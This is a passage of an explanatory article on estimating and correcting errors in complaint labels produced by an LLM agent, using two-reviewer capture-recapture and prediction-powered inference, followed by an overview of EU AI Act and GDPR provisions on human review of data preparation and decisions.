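estimated number of errors = (found by Ana × found by Ben)/found by both = (40 × 30)/20 = 60

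Together they found 50 different errors, so about ten remain undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and an approximate 95% interval for the total number of errors is 50 to 70.

Ana and Ben should confirm each error before counting it. If five of Ana's 40 were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 35 × 30/20, or about 53 errors.

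The estimate also assumes that Ana is no more likely to find an error that Ben found than one he missed. That fails if they share a blind spot. Suppose the table contains another 40 errors that both miss because neither knows that the office files late refunds under billing. Their lists and the estimate of 60 would not change, but the table would contain 100 errors, 50 of which neither had found.

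The same problem arises when some errors are merely harder to find than others. The table gives the average results for two reviewers checking data that contain 50 misspelt values and 50 errors that require the rules to detect. The reviewers work independently, and each detects the two kinds of error at the rates that Beck and colleagues found.

| Kind of error | Errors present | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Estimated total |
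|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt values | 50 | 41 | 33.6 | 50 |
| Errors that require the rules | 50 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 50 |
| Both kinds in one calculation | 100 | 56.5 | 38.4 | 83 |

If the office put both kinds in one calculation, it would expect about eight or nine unseen errors when there are 25. Calculating each kind separately removes the bias. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relies on a similar condition to combine several imperfect labels without a trusted reference. The labels may share causes of error if the analyst has recorded those causes, but the remaining errors must be independent once the analysis accounts for the recorded causes and the true label. This condition fails when the reviewers share a cause of error that neither knows about, because nobody can record it.

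Showing both reviewers the agent's label would create the same dependence, so Ana and Ben should label the records without seeing it and compare their answers with the agent's afterwards. They should also know different things, because a billing specialist and someone from a branch will probably miss different errors, while two people with the same training may miss the same ones.

### Correcting a percentage without correcting every label

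Many people who use the complaints table want totals, such as the share of complaints about billing, rather than individual labels. If the agent labelled 15% of 100,000 complaints "billing", the ordinary margin of error on that share would be only about 0.2 percentage points, but this margin covers chance and not the agent's mistakes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating predicted labels as real observations is invalid and leads researchers to report effects that don't exist. For example, an agent that recognises billing complaints less often in one branch would create a false difference between branches, and the large number of records would make that difference look certain.

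Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the estimate with a small random sample of human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for a mean. In slightly simpler notation, it is

estimate = λM + (H − λm)

M is the model's average over the records people haven't labelled. H is the average of the human labels in the sample people did label, and m is the model's average over the same sample. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels.

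Suppose people label 500 random complaints without seeing the agent's answers. They mark 19% as billing, while the agent marked 16% of the same complaints. Across the other 99,500, the agent marked 15%. With λ = 1, the estimate is

15% + (19% − 16%) = 18%

The sample shows that the agent misses some billing complaints and underreports them by about three points. The correction works because the sample people reviewed is random, so M and m are equal on average. For any fixed λ, the two model terms therefore cancel on average, and the estimate is unbiased even when the model is biased.

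The estimate of 18% is more precise than the 19% the office would report from the people's labels alone. Suppose the people and the agent disagreed on 25 of the 500 complaints, with 20 that only the people marked as billing and five that only the agent did. The 18% estimate then has a margin of error of about 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 for the people's figure. The office would need about 1,550 human labels to reach the same precision without the agent.

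The gain in precision depends on how well the agent's labels match the people's. With a good choice of λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human sample alone, and only equally precise if the agent labels at random. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* provides formulas and software to calculate how many human labels a study needs.

Similar methods can correct regressions, such as one testing whether billing complaints take longer to resolve. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the corrected result can be more precise if the office stores the model's probabilities instead of only its chosen label. If the agent gives a complaint a 55% probability of being about billing and 45% of being about delivery, the office would store both numbers instead of only "billing". The paper also describes design-based supervised learning, which works when some records had a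 higher chance of selection, as long as the chances are known. An office could therefore label a larger share of its safety complaints and still get a valid result for the whole table.

In their basic form, all these methods treat the human labels as correct. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that coders make random mistakes even when the rule is clear, and proposes a method that uses several imperfect human labels for each item. For a simple percentage, the earlier correction for an imperfect auditor also works. If the coders miss a fifth of the billing complaints and wrongly count 2% of the other items as billing complaints, an estimate of 18% becomes (0.18 − 0.02)/0.78, or about 20.5%.

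Correcting the percentage doesn't fix the wrong labels in the table. The office can publish a sound estimate of the share of complaints that are about billing, but that won't help a customer whose complaint went to the wrong department. The estimate also leaves out the 400 missing complaints unless the office draws its sample from the original files.

### What the law requires of a human reviewer

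European law sometimes requires human involvement, but neither the EU's AI Act nor its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a minimum detection rate for errors. Most provisions that mention people concern decisions or the operation of AI systems. The table shows the status of the main provisions in December 2026.

| Provision | What it covers | Does it cover data preparation? | What it requires of people | When it applies |
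|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Data for training, validating and testing high-risk AI systems | Yes, including labelling and cleaning | No specific human check | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems in use | Only if the system preparing the data is itself high-risk | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | From the same dates |
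| GDPR, Article 5 | Personal data, which must be accurate | Yes | No specific human check | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Only if the preparation amounts to such a decision | Human intervention on request in many cases | Since May 2018 |

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

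*Article 10*, which the European Commission publishes with its 2026 amendments, lists annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation. It requires datasets to suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people the system concerns, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. If an agency used labels from an LLM agent to train a system that assesses benefit claims, Article 10 would cover those labels, but the agency could meet the standard with software checks, human review or both. Auditing a sample of the labels would let the agency estimate the error rate and support a claim that errors are few.

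Whether the agent that prepares the data counts as high-risk is a separate question. *Article 6* exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a later assessment. *Recital 53*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives examples close to data curation, including structuring unstructured data, sorting documents into categories, finding duplicates and linking data sources. A system that profiles people in one of the listed areas can't use the exemption. An agent that sorts complaints by topic for a chart is therefore probably not high-risk, but one that scores each claimant's likelihood of fraud may be.

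Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as confirming that human involvement "has no effect" on classification, because it can't change what the system is for. Human involvement may still help show that a system's task is only preparatory. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as covering agents that work together, except for separable parts that do procedural or preparatory work. The draft, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

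*Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters for the same reason as with Ana and Ben, since two people with a shared blind spot would accept the same false match.

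*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on providers, who develop the system, and pays too little attention to design and context as causes. A provider can warn users about over-reliance, but the employer decides how long they get to review each case. Technical standards might eventually supply a test, but only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

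An organisation could test its reviewers by adding known errors to the data they check. The results would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate, because someone can understand automation bias and still miss most of the errors.

Data-protection law instead tests whether a decision is solely automated. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data-protection regulators wrote that a token human gesture doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should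 consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test in the law itself, treating a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so the text may have changed.

Merging files or labelling complaints for a chart isn't normally a decision about a person, but preparing data can be hard to separate from making a decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if the complaints agent labels refund requests "likely fraudulent" and staff reject nearly all of those requests, the label might count as the decision, even though an employee formally rejects each one. The employee's involvement would be meaningful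 only if they read the complaint and the evidence and were free to pay the refund.
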